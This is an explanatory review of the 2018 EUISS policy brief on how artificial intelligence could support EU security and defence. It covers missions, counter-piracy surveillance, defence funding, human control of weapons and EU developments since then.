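# The 2018 EUISS brief on artificial intelligence in EU security and defence

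## What is the brief, and what was the EU doing about military AI in 2018?

*Artificial Intelligence: What implications for EU security and defence?* is an eight-page policy brief by Daniel Fiott and Gustav Lindstrom. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's think tank on foreign, security and defence policy, published it as Brief 10 of 2018, and the EUISS catalogue dates it to 8 November. Fiott and Lindstrom ask how artificial intelligence (AI) could help the EU deal with security and defence threats. They describe AI as a "strategic enabler" that improves other capabilities but is not a weapon or capability by itself. They say it could help the EU detect threats, prepare its missions abroad and protect their personnel, and help European industry make military equipment. They add that the implications are still "largely unknown" and that human operators will keep control of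 such systems until the technology matures.

The brief defines AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting on them, and that sometimes learn from experience. It credits this definition to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### The institute and the authors

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, created the EUISS in its present form in 2001. The institute is based in Paris and has a liaison office in Brussels. When the brief appeared, the institute operated under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014), which gives it the task of contributing to EU strategic thinking through analysis, foresight and debate. The decision grants the director and the analysts "intellectual independence and operational autonomy".

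Under the same decision, the Political and Security Committee, a body of member-state representatives, supervises the institute. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, gives it operational direction and chairs its board, in person or through a representative. Each member state has a seat on the board, which approves the work programme and the budget. The member states fund the institute according to their national income.

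In November 2018 Lindstrom was the institute's director and Fiott its Security and Defence Editor. Their brief is analysis and does not bind the EU or its members. But the EUISS director answers to a board of government representatives, which appoints the director on the High Representative's recommendation. Lindstrom and Fiott therefore worked close to the policies they discussed, which may help to explain why they mostly take the EU's existing bodies and programmes as given and look for places where AI would fit.

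### Missions and defence instruments

Much of the brief concerns the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), under which the EU sends civilian missions and military operations abroad. The Council launches each mission by unanimous decision, and the member states supply most of the personnel and equipment, according to *Missions and Operations* (2026) from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service.

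The EU Monitoring Mission in Georgia is a civilian example. The EU set it up in September 2008, after the war between Russia and Georgia, and its unarmed monitors patrol day and night near the boundary lines with South Ossetia and Abkhazia. Operation Atalanta, a naval operation launched in December 2008, is a military example. It counters piracy and protects World Food Programme ships off the Horn of Africa. Both were active when Fiott and Lindstrom wrote the brief, and both continue. In 2026 the EEAS page *About Missions and Operations* listed 22 missions and operations, with more than 3,500 military and 1,300 civilian personnel.

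Defence equipment was a newer field for the EU. In 2016 its Global Strategy, a foreign policy programme, had made strategic autonomy a long-term aim, meaning the ability to act in security and defence without depending on others. Several instruments followed or changed shape, and the European Defence Agency's *The EU Capability Development Priorities* (2018) explains how they fit together:

- The Capability Development Plan identifies the military capabilities on which member states should concentrate their joint efforts. The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps member states plan and develop capabilities together, has updated it regularly since 2008.
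- Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework in which member states run joint defence projects.
- The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for joint defence research and development out of the EU budget.
- The Preparatory Action on Defence Research was the EDF's forerunner, a small programme for trying out EU funding of military research.

The Council established PESCO in December 2017 with 25 member states, less than a year before the brief came out. The first 17 projects included a European Medical Command, cyber rapid response teams and an upgrade of maritime surveillance (EEAS, 2018). The Council added 17 more later in November 2018, according to WiredGov's *Defence cooperation* (2018).

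The EDF did not yet exist, but in June 2018 the Commission had proposed €13 billion for it for 2021 to 2027, with €4.1 billion for research and €8.9 billion for development. Under the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2018), a project would need at least three participants from three member states. The EU would pay the whole cost of the research phase, then up to 20% of prototype costs and up to 80% of certification and testing costs. PESCO projects could receive a bonus of 10%. The EU would own none of the resulting equipment. The Commission also set aside 5% of the fund, about €650 million over seven years, for "disruptive, high-risk innovation". Fiott and Lindstrom connect this share with the need for AI research, though it would cover all disruptive technologies.

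The Preparatory Action was already under way. It was a departure because Horizon 2020, the EU's €80 billion research programme, could fund only civilian research or research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses (*Factsheet* on the Preparatory Action, 2017). The European Commission's *About PADR* gives the Preparatory Action's budget as €90 million for 2017 to 2019, eventually spread across 18 projects. One of them, Ocean2020, received €35 million to integrate drones and unmanned submarines into fleet operations.

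AI had a modest place in these plans. The EDA revised the Capability Development Plan in June 2018 and drew 11 unranked priorities from it. One covers "cross-domain capabilities", and within it the agency's brochure lists AI first among innovative technologies that also include unmanned systems and advanced materials. Fiott and Lindstrom write that the plan identifies AI as a future strategic enabler. This slightly overstates the brochure, which lists AI as a technology worth developing but does not use their term. They are more cautious about the other instruments, writing that a foresight project under the Preparatory Action "could include elements of AI in the future" and that PESCO projects "could eventually focus on AI".

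### AI policy in 2018

The EU's larger commitments on AI that year were civilian. On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries (Norway and 24 of the then 28 EU members) signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents the declaration as a response to questions of competitiveness, research, employment, ethics and law, and does not mention defence. Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia joined between May and July, so every EU member had signed by the time the brief appeared. Fiott and Lindstrom give only the April figure.

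Two weeks after the declaration, the Commission published its own plan, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), in which it promised to raise AI spending under Horizon 2020 to around €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, an increase of about 70%. This was partly a response to Europe's lower private investment in AI, which the Commission put at €2.4 to 3.2 billion in 2016, against €6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America.

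Fiott and Lindstrom cite the €1.5 billion as a sign that the Commission had begun to act more strategically. Horizon 2020 could not fund purely military work, so this money could contribute to military AI only if civilian results carried over. The Preparatory Action could fund military work, but its entire budget was less than a sixteenth of that sum.

The public argument about military AI was mostly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on them by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Parliament wanted the EU to adopt a common position ensuring "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", meaning the selection and attack of individual targets. It wanted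 the position adopted before November, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states were discussing such weapons at the United Nations, were due to meet. Members warned that badly written code or a cyber-attack could make an autonomous weapon malfunction. They also noted that EU forces operated no such weapons at the time, and signalled that they would press the matter in the negotiations on the EDF.

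The European Parliament's resolution also called for an international ban on killer robots (Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). The news site Verdict noted that the resolution was not binding.

Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, spoke in Parliament the day before the vote. Psaledakis (2018) quotes her as saying that the debate might look like one about "some distant future or about science fiction. It's not." According to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, she argued that humans must make the decisions on lethal force and remain accountable for them, and that the UN convention is the right place to negotiate rules. She also said that because the technology is dual-use, those rules should not hamper civilian research, including on AI.

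Fiott and Lindstrom mention the resolution early on and accept that the concerns behind it are genuine, then turn to the wider range of things AI might do for the EU. The EDA took a similar approach. Its annual conference, held the same month, dealt with AI in unmanned military systems, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI in unmanned military systems* describes a discussion of opportunities as well as challenges.

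Part of the pressure came from abroad. The brief's main American example is Project Maven, a programme to develop algorithms that help the military interpret surveillance data from satellites and drones. Fiott and Lindstrom report that two US military commands, Africa Command and Central Command, were already using the technology to mine data from drones. They also mention China's state-backed research on facial recognition and cloud computing, and to a lesser extent Russia. Maven is the most telling comparison because it was already in use in the field and many of the uses the brief proposes for EU missions also involve interpreting images. The EU had a small counterpart in its Satellite Centre, which analyses satellite images and was using AI to detect ships.

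### The institute's earlier paper

The institute had looked at military AI two years before. On 18 November 2016 the EUISS published *The military and the machine*, a two-page paper by Stanley-Lockman (2016), then its Defence Data Research Assistant. She acknowledged that the debate centred on lethal autonomous weapons but wrote about uses "further away from the frontlines". She thought the nearest uses were in command, communications, intelligence and surveillance: facial recognition, software that cleans up shaky video, and algorithms that find patterns in images and text. Officers on long shifts make mistakes because they are tired, and a machine can search the same material faster and more consistently. In such work AI speeds up a task but does not necessarily change it, which is already close to the idea of AI as an enabler.

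She was cautious about how far the change would go. Most of the talent worked in commercial technology companies, and defence ministries had to compete with venture capital for it. An algorithm built for one setting often could not be used in another, even when the software was open source. She concluded that technological disruption of conflict was "likely to occur, but it is not inevitable".

The rest of the paper is about military organisation. Stanley-Lockman expected warrant officers, the senior technical experts in armed forces, to spend less time on the parts of a vehicle or aircraft and more on networks and algorithms that change as they learn. Battle captains, who manage the flow of information during an operation, could hand over guard duty and paperwork. Commanders might trust their subordinates more if the information reaching them was more reliable, but ranks might also have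 less reason to talk to each other. She also warned that if events moved too fast for people to process, armed forces could come to rely on machines without having decided to.

The EU barely appears in those two pages, except as the funder of the coming Preparatory Action, and the armed forces under discussion could belong to any technologically advanced country. Fiott and Lindstrom also focus on uses other than killing, but ask where these might fit within the EU's own institutions and operations. They name specific operations such as Atalanta, offices in the EEAS, the databases in which the EU records military capabilities, and the funds that might pay for new ones. Officials in Brussels could check such proposals against their own work. They write much less about Stanley-Lockman's other subject, what happens to soldiers and chains of command once machines take over part of the job.

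## How does the brief say AI could help EU missions and defence?

Fiott and Lindstrom think AI should be treated as a way to improve what missions and armed forces already have. They think it is a mistake to treat it as a capability in its own right, like a helicopter or a field hospital. They would rather talk about supply chains that AI supports, cyber defence that it strengthens or drones built to use it. On this view, the EU should look for places in its existing work where AI would help, as much of the brief does.

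The brief then qualifies this by saying that AI cannot be compared with enablers such as electricity or fuel, because it implies a "fundamental paradigm shift" in how people make decisions in conflict. Near the end, it urges the EU to grasp AI's "game-changing attributes". These statements are consistent up to a point. An enabler can have very large effects. Radio, for example, is not a weapon, but it changed how armies fight. The contrast with fuel is also reasonable, because software that ranks roads takes over part of a driver's choice, whereas extra fuel leaves that choice to the driver.

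In the first-page summary, Fiott and Lindstrom write that AI platforms need time to mature, so AI will remain a strategic enabler "for the time being". The body of the brief uses the term to describe what kind of thing AI is, but the summary uses it for a stage that AI will leave as it becomes more autonomous. They do not say what AI would be after that. If AI changes how people make decisions, one would also expect examples of changed procedures. In nearly all of their examples, the EU's committees, planners and commanders keep their current roles and get better or faster information.

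### Detection, preparation and protection

Fiott and Lindstrom sort the uses in missions into three groups, the first of which is detection. AI could gather data over large areas without extra staff. Two parts of the EEAS could also use it to search open sources for signs that a country is becoming fragile: PRISM, which works on conflict prevention and mediation, and the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which joins the EU's civilian and military intelligence analysts. The hope is to close the gap between detecting a crisis and acting early. However, part of that gap is political, because even with an earlier warning, a new mission needs a unanimous Council decision.

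Such tools now exist outside the CSDP. Levantino and Stroppa (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union's Civilian Common Security and Defence*, cite a United Nations dashboard that tracks crisis risks and has reportedly helped to monitor hate speech and religious violence in Sri Lanka. They also warn that good data is scarce in a crisis, that a model built on data from one region may fail in another, and that such systems can miss unprecedented events.

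The other detection proposals are more local. AI could help choose sites for refugee camps by locating water and aid delivery routes. It could also monitor sea areas for naval operations and support border missions with biometrics and facial recognition.

The brief's boldest idea about preparation is to let software rank policy options. Planners would set the criteria in advance, and the software would compare options by cost, staff, equipment, effect on local communities and, "in the extreme", likely casualties. This could change how planners draft the documents behind a deployment, from the first crisis management concept to the operation plan, and shorten the cycle of planning, deciding and acting. Fiott and Lindstrom concede that prediction is harder where data is scarce. Data on casualties probably would be scarce, because EU missions are few and their mandates differ widely.

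The criteria are a separate problem, because someone has to decide how much money, or how much harm to a local community, weighs as much as one casualty. Governments that disagree about a mission are likely to disagree about those weights too, and a single ranking could hide the disagreement. Levantino and Stroppa are also concerned that if decision-makers use an opaque AI tool to allocate a mission's resources, they may be unable to explain or justify the result.

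AI could also make exercises more realistic by imitating particular adversaries or terrorist groups from their past actions and doctrines, though Fiott and Lindstrom doubt that it could fully recreate the surprise of a terrorist attack. Their evidence on training is a 2016 case in which AI running on a Raspberry Pi, a small and very cheap computer, beat a fighter pilot in a simulator. The case shows that a strong simulated opponent needs little hardware. It is weaker evidence about the exercises that the EU runs for its crisis planners, because a political crisis, unlike a dogfight, usually has no clear winner.

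The brief's logistics proposals are more ordinary and more plausible. Sensors could detect a fault before an engine fails and alert the supplier to ship a replacement part. Software could identify safe bases, landing strips and evacuation routes. Self-driving vehicles could carry supplies, and automated sentries could guard the roads, which aid workers and diplomats also use.

Protection covers the widest range of technology, including the most contentious. In a demanding operation such as separating enemy forces, Fiott and Lindstrom imagine air, sea and land vehicles carrying out rescues and evacuations. Some would be near-autonomous, with a person "on the loop" who supervises and can step in, and others fully autonomous, with the person "out of the loop". Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find or receive a target and then dive into it, could support troops in hostile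 territory or after a terrorist attack. Fiott and Lindstrom cite Mali as evidence that EU personnel face such dangers. The EU training mission there deployed its Quick Reaction Force after the attack on the Le Campement leisure centre in June 2017.

AI could also support protection by exposing fake images, video and audio in disinformation campaigns and helping the EU spread its own messages quickly. In cyber defence, it could analyse traffic on EU networks and pick out unusual or unauthorised behaviour.

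### A counter-piracy operation, step by step

Fiott and Lindstrom suggest that an operation like Atalanta could use deep learning to predict or detect abnormal behaviour at sea. In deep learning, layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from data. The brief does not explain how an operation would use the technique, but its figure of ship detection at the EU Satellite Centre (SatCen) shows some of the steps. Most of the other steps come from documents of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which the brief does not mention.

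1. A satellite photographs the sea or scans it with radar, which also works at night and through cloud. The EU already had this. A 2015 leaflet, EMSA's *Maritime Surveillance in Practice*, describes a service for the EU's anti-piracy force that combined ships' position reports with piracy risk profiles and, on request, satellite detections.
2. Software finds the ships in the image and measures them. It can do this by outlining a ship, counting the pixels from bow to stern and multiplying by the distance that each pixel covers. The length helps to tell a small boat from a merchant ship. SatCen could produce such results in 2018, but how far it used them in daily work is unclear.
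3. The system compares the detections with the position reports. A ship that matches no report may have switched off its transmitter or may never have had one. This too existed.
4. A program flags abnormal behaviour. Alerts based on set patterns existed, while the deep-learning version was a proposal.
5. An officer decides whether to call the ship, send a patrol or do nothing. People made this decision in 2018, and Fiott and Lindstrom do not suggest handing it over.

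On the second step, the brief claims more than SatCen's own staff did. Fiott and Lindstrom write that the centre "is already using AI systems to monitor open water areas". Five days after the brief's publication date, Albani, Lazzarini and colleagues (2018), in *From Research & Innovation to Operations*, described SatCen's machine-learning service for detecting objects as a demonstrator still under development. Their worked examples are planes and cars, while boats and anomaly detection appear on a slide about the way forward. The brief's ship image may come from a different tool, since ships show up on radar as bright spots and software can find them without machine learning. The image is good evidence that SatCen could detect ships automatically, but not that it was already using AI to monitor the sea.

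The EU had more in place for the fourth step than the brief suggests. EMSA reported that in 2017 it had over 20 algorithms that alerted operators in real time when ships drifted, met at sea, approached the shore or left their usual routes. Users could set their own rules for these alerts. The EU's anti-piracy force used the wider service. Fiott and Lindstrom had in mind a system that would find odd behaviour in combined satellite images, drone footage and data from high-altitude platforms, "when such technologies are available and permitted". Their caution was justified, because EMSA planned only to explore the potential of high-altitude platforms in 2018.

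The brief presents AI as a way to watch more sea without more staff, so the number of false alarms matters. On one day in 2017, EMSA detected 82,343 different vessels across all its monitoring, each through more than one source. If an algorithm wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have over 800 false alarms to check. Atalanta would see far fewer ships, but its staff would face the same problem on a smaller scale. The matching in the third step also depends on governments sharing data. When EUNAVFOR, the EU's naval force, launched an earlier monitoring service with EMSA, the EUNAVFOR commander noted that only 66 flag states were donating position data.

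An algorithm can flag a drifting ship, but someone still has to find out whether it has broken down, is under attack or is waiting for a berth. In October 2014, for example, pirates tried to board a Moldovan-flagged cargo ship that had suffered engine trouble 475 miles north-east of Mogadishu. Aircraft and warships closed in to look for the pirates, and the EU force's Maritime Security Centre joined a British office in warning merchant ships nearby.

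The EU has since made more use of the earlier steps. According to EMSA's *EUNAVFOR ATALANTA*, the naval operation orders radar images at short notice to find vessels that do not report their positions. EMSA calls the detection service highly effective even for small or wooden boats, but gives no detection rate. EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring* (2024) lists navies among the users of the behaviour alerts and gives piracy prevention as an example.

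### Developing equipment

Fiott and Lindstrom also apply the enabler idea to the defence industry, from the design of equipment to its upkeep. At the prototype stage, AI could model how a system will perform and what its maintenance, repair and overhaul will cost. In the factory, robots and additive manufacturing (3D printing) could make up for a shortage of skilled workers. AI could also control how much material goes into a part, based on its strength or blast resistance. Management software could help firms avoid late deliveries. Other tools could search civil and military databases for applicable standards, or look for new suppliers, factoring in security of supply.

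Fiott and Lindstrom's last proposal is to apply AI to the EU's databases and catalogues of member states' military capabilities, which planners use for PESCO, the Capability Development Plan and an annual review of national defence plans. They think AI could help planners track inventories, find redundancies and estimate what the listed equipment will cost to run. This is one of their most practical suggestions, because the databases already exist and the work involves no weapons. Its value would depend on what governments enter, since software cannot find a duplicate or a gap in equipment that a member state has not declared.

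The brief cites no trial or working system for any of these industrial uses. The only concrete project it mentions is Ocean2020, a naval drone project under the Preparatory Action, and it says only that AI could "amplify" the project's work of combining data from many sensors. The proposals are plausible, and several would apply equally to a car manufacturer, but the brief does not indicate how much time or money they would save.

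### The charts

Fiott and Lindstrom say that AI changes how people make decisions. They argue that readers need to know its different branches, and they provide a chart of seven. The chart's definitions are loose. Machine learning means systems that improve by learning from data, but the chart describes it as gathering, interpreting and acting on data, and mentions learning only under deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, but the chart shows these networks as a separate branch. The chart also describes deep learning as not tied to any particular task, but SatCen's demonstrator was a deep-learning system whose task was to find planes and cars.

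The entry for artificial superintelligence combines surpassing human intelligence with surpassing human control. A system could do one without the other, and the difference matters because the paper's argument relies on people staying in charge.

The errors weaken the argument only slightly, because Fiott and Lindstrom hardly use the chart afterwards. They mention deep learning in the passage on Atalanta but otherwise write of "AI-enabled" systems in general, so an official cannot tell which proposals need large amounts of training data and which need only ordinary software. Ranking options by criteria that planners have fixed in advance, for example, may need no machine learning.

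Another chart, labelled "AI applicability", sets nine CSDP tasks, from conflict prevention to the separation of forces, against seven uses of AI, from data management to behavioural prediction. Fiott and Lindstrom do not explain in the text how they rated any of the 63 combinations. The chart is credited to Scopus, a database of academic publications. Scopus is a natural source for the brief's count of AI articles, which carries the same credit, but it is hard to see how it could show whether AI suits disarmament or border monitoring. The credit may be a mistake. Without a stated method, the chart is best read as the judgement of two experienced analysts.

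### Responsibility and proliferation

Fiott and Lindstrom name two unintended consequences. The first is legal and moral. They question the ethics of using autonomous systems to identify, track and target people, and of using facial recognition in civilian missions. They also raise the problem of accountability if a system exceeds the limits people have set for it. The second is proliferation, since non-state actors could acquire the same technology.

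The brief does not apply these concerns to its own examples. The rescue vehicles with no person in the loop are easier to defend than they sound, because Parliament's 2018 demand was for human control over selecting and attacking targets, and an evacuation vehicle does neither. It could still run someone over or carry the wounded into gunfire, and the brief does not say who would be responsible.

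Loitering munitions are a harder case because their purpose is to strike, and Fiott and Lindstrom do not say whether a person would approve each target. They also suggest that AI could help personnel tell hostile forces from civilians when fighters disguise themselves or take hostages. A wrong label could lead directly to a civilian's death. In the summary they write that human operators will keep control, but they do not attach that condition to either example. The one formal safeguard they mention, an ethical, legal and societal review, covers EU-funded research projects and would not govern how a mission used the results.

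The brief first presents facial recognition as a benefit for border missions, with a short reminder about privacy and data security, and later as an ethical problem. Whether the two passages conflict depends on what the system does. Levantino and Stroppa distinguish verification, which checks that a traveller is who they claim to be, from identification, which establishes who an unknown person is. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, classes remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes from that category systems that only verify identity. The brief refers only to "customs checks and monitoring", which could include both.

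Levantino and Stroppa add that accuracy depends on image quality and on how well the training data represent the people being checked, and that even an accurate system can reveal someone's ethnic origin. Missions such as the one in Libya also help local authorities to secure their borders. EU law may not bind those authorities, so a mission could help to introduce a system whose later use it cannot supervise.

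The brief devotes very little space to proliferation, although it contains evidence that proliferation had begun. In the passage on disinformation, Fiott and Lindstrom note that some governments and criminal networks were already developing AI to imitate legitimate organisations and individuals. They propose using AI to expose the fakes. For military uses, they expect the EU to favour multilateral responses but don't say what these should contain.

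### Reading and reasoning

Fiott and Lindstrom expected humans to keep control because they forecast that AI would work alongside people "for quite some time" before it became substantially autonomous. AI could read data, they wrote, but its ability to interpret it was limited. There was "still a gap between reading and reasoning", which people would have to fill. The brief gives no dates, so the forecast is difficult to prove wrong.

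That description was fair in 2018, but AI reasoning has since advanced much faster than the brief's wording suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions gold-medal performance at the world finals of a leading programming contest and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Both require long chains of reasoning.

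Reading images has proved hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. The brief had the order wrong in this respect, since models that do advanced mathematics can still miscount objects in a picture.

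Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores understate how models do on ordinary tasks. Both tests used general-purpose models, and a specialised ship detector may do better or worse on radar images. The results matter more for proposals such as using drone swarms to understand what is happening in a crowded city, where a system must interpret scenes it was not prepared for and be right every time.

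The forecast also ties human control to the immaturity of the technology, which suggests that the need for control would fade once AI improved. Levantino and Stroppa instead want people to keep the final authority, above all where decisions can have serious political, legal or humanitarian consequences, and to know enough about AI to check its output rather than trust it automatically. Their reason for human control would still apply if a system made no mistakes with images.

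## What did the brief advise, and what has the EU done since?

The brief has no numbered recommendations. Its advice is scattered through the text, and Fiott and Lindstrom are firmer about some points than others. They say plainly that the EU should pay more attention to turning basic research into applied research and innovation, in both the civil and defence sectors. They are equally firm that ties with civilian firms and research institutes are "of paramount importance", because they expect most progress in AI to come from the civil sector.

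The brief's other suggestions are less specific. It says the EDF gives the EU "an opportunity to think through" how AI might apply to defence and how much to invest in it. It suggests that joint reflection with NATO could help, especially as the alliance planned to use AI-backed technology in its Trident Juncture exercise in autumn 2018. On international rules, it only predicts that a future EU strategy "will likely stress" multilateral responses to military AI. Its authors probably favoured such responses, but they do not say so.

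The EU has since taken some action on each of these points. Much of the advice matched plans that the Commission and the EDA already had in 2018, so this isn't evidence that the brief influenced the EU.

### Articles and patents

Fiott and Lindstrom argue for applied research because Europe produces many publications but few patents. They searched Scopus for the keyword "Artificial Intelligence" and found 62,000 articles published worldwide since 2008. The EU then had 28 members, including the United Kingdom.

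| Location | Articles | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| EU-28 | 19,051 | 30.7% |
| EU-28 without the UK | 15,504 | 25.0% |
| China | 9,671 | 15.6% |
| United States | 9,572 | 15.4% |
| United Kingdom | 3,547 | 5.7% |

Without the UK, the EU's share falls to a quarter of the total, still about 1.6 times China's. The claim that the EU was one of the world leaders in academic AI research therefore holds after Brexit. However, the brief does not explain how it counted jointly written articles. If an article by authors in Paris and Berlin counted once for France and once for Germany, the EU total is too high.

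A keyword count can also miss articles on neural networks or computer vision that never use the words "artificial intelligence", and it may include articles that mention AI only in passing. The chart covers only journals, although computer scientists publish much of their best-known AI work at conferences. It gives a minor article the same weight as one that changed the field. Because it adds up a whole decade, it cannot show whether China was catching up.

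Fiott and Lindstrom concede part of this. They counted publications because figures on what countries spend on AI research were scarce, and warn that the number of articles is not a reliable guide to investment or to whether the research has any use in defence.

The patent evidence is weaker. The brief reports over 200 AI-related patents on the European Patent Register, compared with over 450 for cloud computing and over 10,000 for products related to cars. It says manufacturers from outside the EU filed many of the AI patents, but doesn't give a number. The comparison with cars mostly shows that the car industry is older and larger. To show that Europe was bad at applying its research, the brief would have needed to compare European firms' AI patents with those of American or Chinese firms.

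The conclusion was probably right anyway. The Commission's figures for 2016 support it better than the patents do, because they put private AI investment in North America at several times the European level.

### Research and civilian firms

The EU has since created several links between civilian research and defence. The largest is the EU Defence Innovation Scheme, which supports start-ups and smaller firms and helps them apply civilian research to military needs. Its budget is about €2 billion, of which €1.46 billion comes from the EDF, according to *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Clapp, 2025). In 2024 the scheme awarded €225 million to about 400 companies. In 2022 the EDA also opened a defence innovation hub, which pays for prizes and early tests of new ideas.

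The EU's biggest AI investments are still civilian. By March 2025 the Commission had announced 13 "AI factories" with almost €2 billion in funding. These give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, data and skilled staff, and are meant to advance fields such as health and manufacturing. Any benefit to defence would be indirect. Clapp concludes that Europe has a strong technological base but has yet to make full use of it for defence. Fiott and Lindstrom wrote something similar seven years earlier.

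Ties with civilian firms have grown mainly through national governments. In January 2026 the French government gave its armed forces access to the models and software of Mistral, a Paris AI company, under a framework agreement. Germany has signed several contracts with Helsing, a Munich defence company founded in 2021, including one to build the AI backbone of a future fighter aircraft. Both examples come from Desmarais's Euronews survey of European military AI, *Europe's AI defence revolution*.

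Officials have also become more worried about depending on such firms. In the EEAS's *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025), the EU Military Committee, which represents the member states' chiefs of defence, notes that civilian technology companies largely drive generative AI, so that a "strategic military enabler" now lies mostly outside government control. In its view, this weakens the EU's strategic autonomy and makes proliferation harder to stop. Fiott and Lindstrom had also seen that companies such as Google and Microsoft led the field, but they concluded that the EU should work with civilian firms, and they ended the brief by suggesting that AI could strengthen strategic autonomy. The two views are compatible, because better software can let a mission do more on its own but leaves it vulnerable if a foreign supplier changes the terms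 or withdraws the product.

### How much to invest

According to Clapp, the EDF now allocates 4% to 8% of its annual budget to emerging and disruptive technologies, including AI, and their share of the 2021 call was over 5%. These shares are in line with the 5% planned in 2018.

The EEAS's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2026), which reviews the EU's 2022 plan for security and defence, puts the EDF's total allocation at more than €6 billion after six annual programmes, with 225 projects funded. The Commission had proposed €13 billion for seven years. If disruptive technologies received 4% to 8% of €6 billion, that would be €240 million to €480 million, compared with the €650 million planned in 2018.

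This share is a poor measure of spending on AI because it covers other new technologies and can leave out AI in projects to build vehicles or guns. Projects from the 2021 call used AI for cyber defence, translation, video analysis and the control of land vehicles. One line of work was "frugal learning", which aims to train good algorithms on very little data. That could be useful to EU missions, where data is often scarce.

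AI is more prominent in the latest awards. Among the projects selected in April 2026, Desmarais lists a large language model that member states could run privately, a European AI support tool and an AI-enabled artillery system. Another project, STRATUS, will develop an AI-powered cyber defence system for drone swarms. It has a Ukrainian subcontractor, so its developers can test the technology on the battlefield. In 2018 Fiott and Lindstrom could only say that EU-funded projects might one day include AI. The new projects are still in development. Roy Lindelauf of the Netherlands Defence Academy told Desmarais that Europe's plans were well thought out but that slow decisions could delay their use.

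Several of the 74 PESCO projects under way in 2026 also involve AI. One of them, AMIDA-UT, is developing automated mapping of urban terrain that can identify target structures and assess damage.

The EDF's rules also limit what it can fund. Clapp explains that research on autonomous weapons must involve meaningful human control, so a weapon that selects and strikes people without such control should not qualify. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures may still receive funding. Members of the European Parliament had promised to raise the subject of autonomous weapons in the EDF negotiations. The rule is not fully clear, because governments and scholars still disagree about what meaningful human control requires.

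Fiott and Lindstrom thought the EDF would help the EU decide how far to invest in military AI. The fund has produced many separate decisions about projects but no published target for AI as a whole. It has allocated about €1 billion a year to defence research and development of every kind, while the US Department of Defense's unclassified spending on AI alone rose from just over $600 million in 2016 to about $1.8 billion in 2024.

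Member states also fund AI from their national budgets. France, for example, announced in 2024 that it would redirect €2 billion of its defence budget towards AI by 2030. Europe still spends far less than the United States. Clapp puts annual spending on military research and development at €14.4 billion for the EU and its members, against €130 billion for the United States. Private investment in AI in 2023 was €62.5 billion in the United States and about €9 billion in the EU and UK together. Within the EU, two member states account for over 80% of spending on defence research and technology.

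The EEAS reports that European spending on defence research and development grew by 20% in 2024, to €13 billion, and projects about €17 billion for 2025. Those totals include everything from ammunition to aircraft, so they do not show how much goes to AI.

### Trustworthy military AI

Clapp describes three EDA projects that address whether armed forces can rely on the AI they buy, a problem that money does not solve. One would create an EU-wide pool of defence data, with rules on security and on each country's control over its own data. Another examines what would make an AI system trustworthy in defence, from technical robustness to being able to trace how it reached a result. The third concerns a common EU framework for testing and certifying military AI, which could spare governments from repeating each other's tests. In April 2025 the EDA was still mapping the requirements for this framework.

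Member states understood AI in different ways, so the EDA has also tried to give them a common vocabulary. Fiott and Lindstrom had a similar aim with their chart of AI's branches.

Certification matters more because the AI Act excludes military use. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep good data and allow for human oversight, but these duties do not cover an army's targeting software. International humanitarian law, national rules and the conditions attached to EU funds still apply. Clapp notes that some experts expect the act to influence later rules on military AI.

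The position of civilian missions is less certain. Levantino and Stroppa advise them to use the AI Act and EU data protection law as benchmarks even where these do not formally apply. They also recommend assessing the effect on human rights before each use of AI, whether or not the law requires it.

### NATO and international rules

Contacts between the EU and NATO have become more regular since 2018. NATO adopted its own AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, and the third EU-NATO joint declaration added emerging technologies as an area of cooperation. The EEAS counts seven structured dialogues between the two organisations, including one on emerging and disruptive technologies. Meetings between the EU's Political and Security Committee and NATO's governing council resumed in 2025. This is the joint reflection that Fiott and Lindstrom suggested, but the EEAS does not report any resulting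 joint AI project or standard.

The Military Committee recommends that EU standards for military AI follow NATO's, and that the dialogue focus more closely on AI to avoid duplicated work. This makes practical sense for the many countries that belong to both organisations, since the same soldiers may serve in an EU mission one year and a NATO one the next.

International rules have advanced less. Finabel (2026), which promotes interoperability between European land forces, finds that the international community is still behind in creating a legally binding framework for AI in armed conflict. Clapp attributes the lack of agreement to geopolitical tension and differing strategic interests, with the United States, for example, preferring flexible standards that favour innovation.

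The EU has supported smaller efforts. In 2022 the Council agreed to fund a project called "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security", and in December 2025 the High Representative proposed amending that decision (Austrian Parliament, *Proposal from the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

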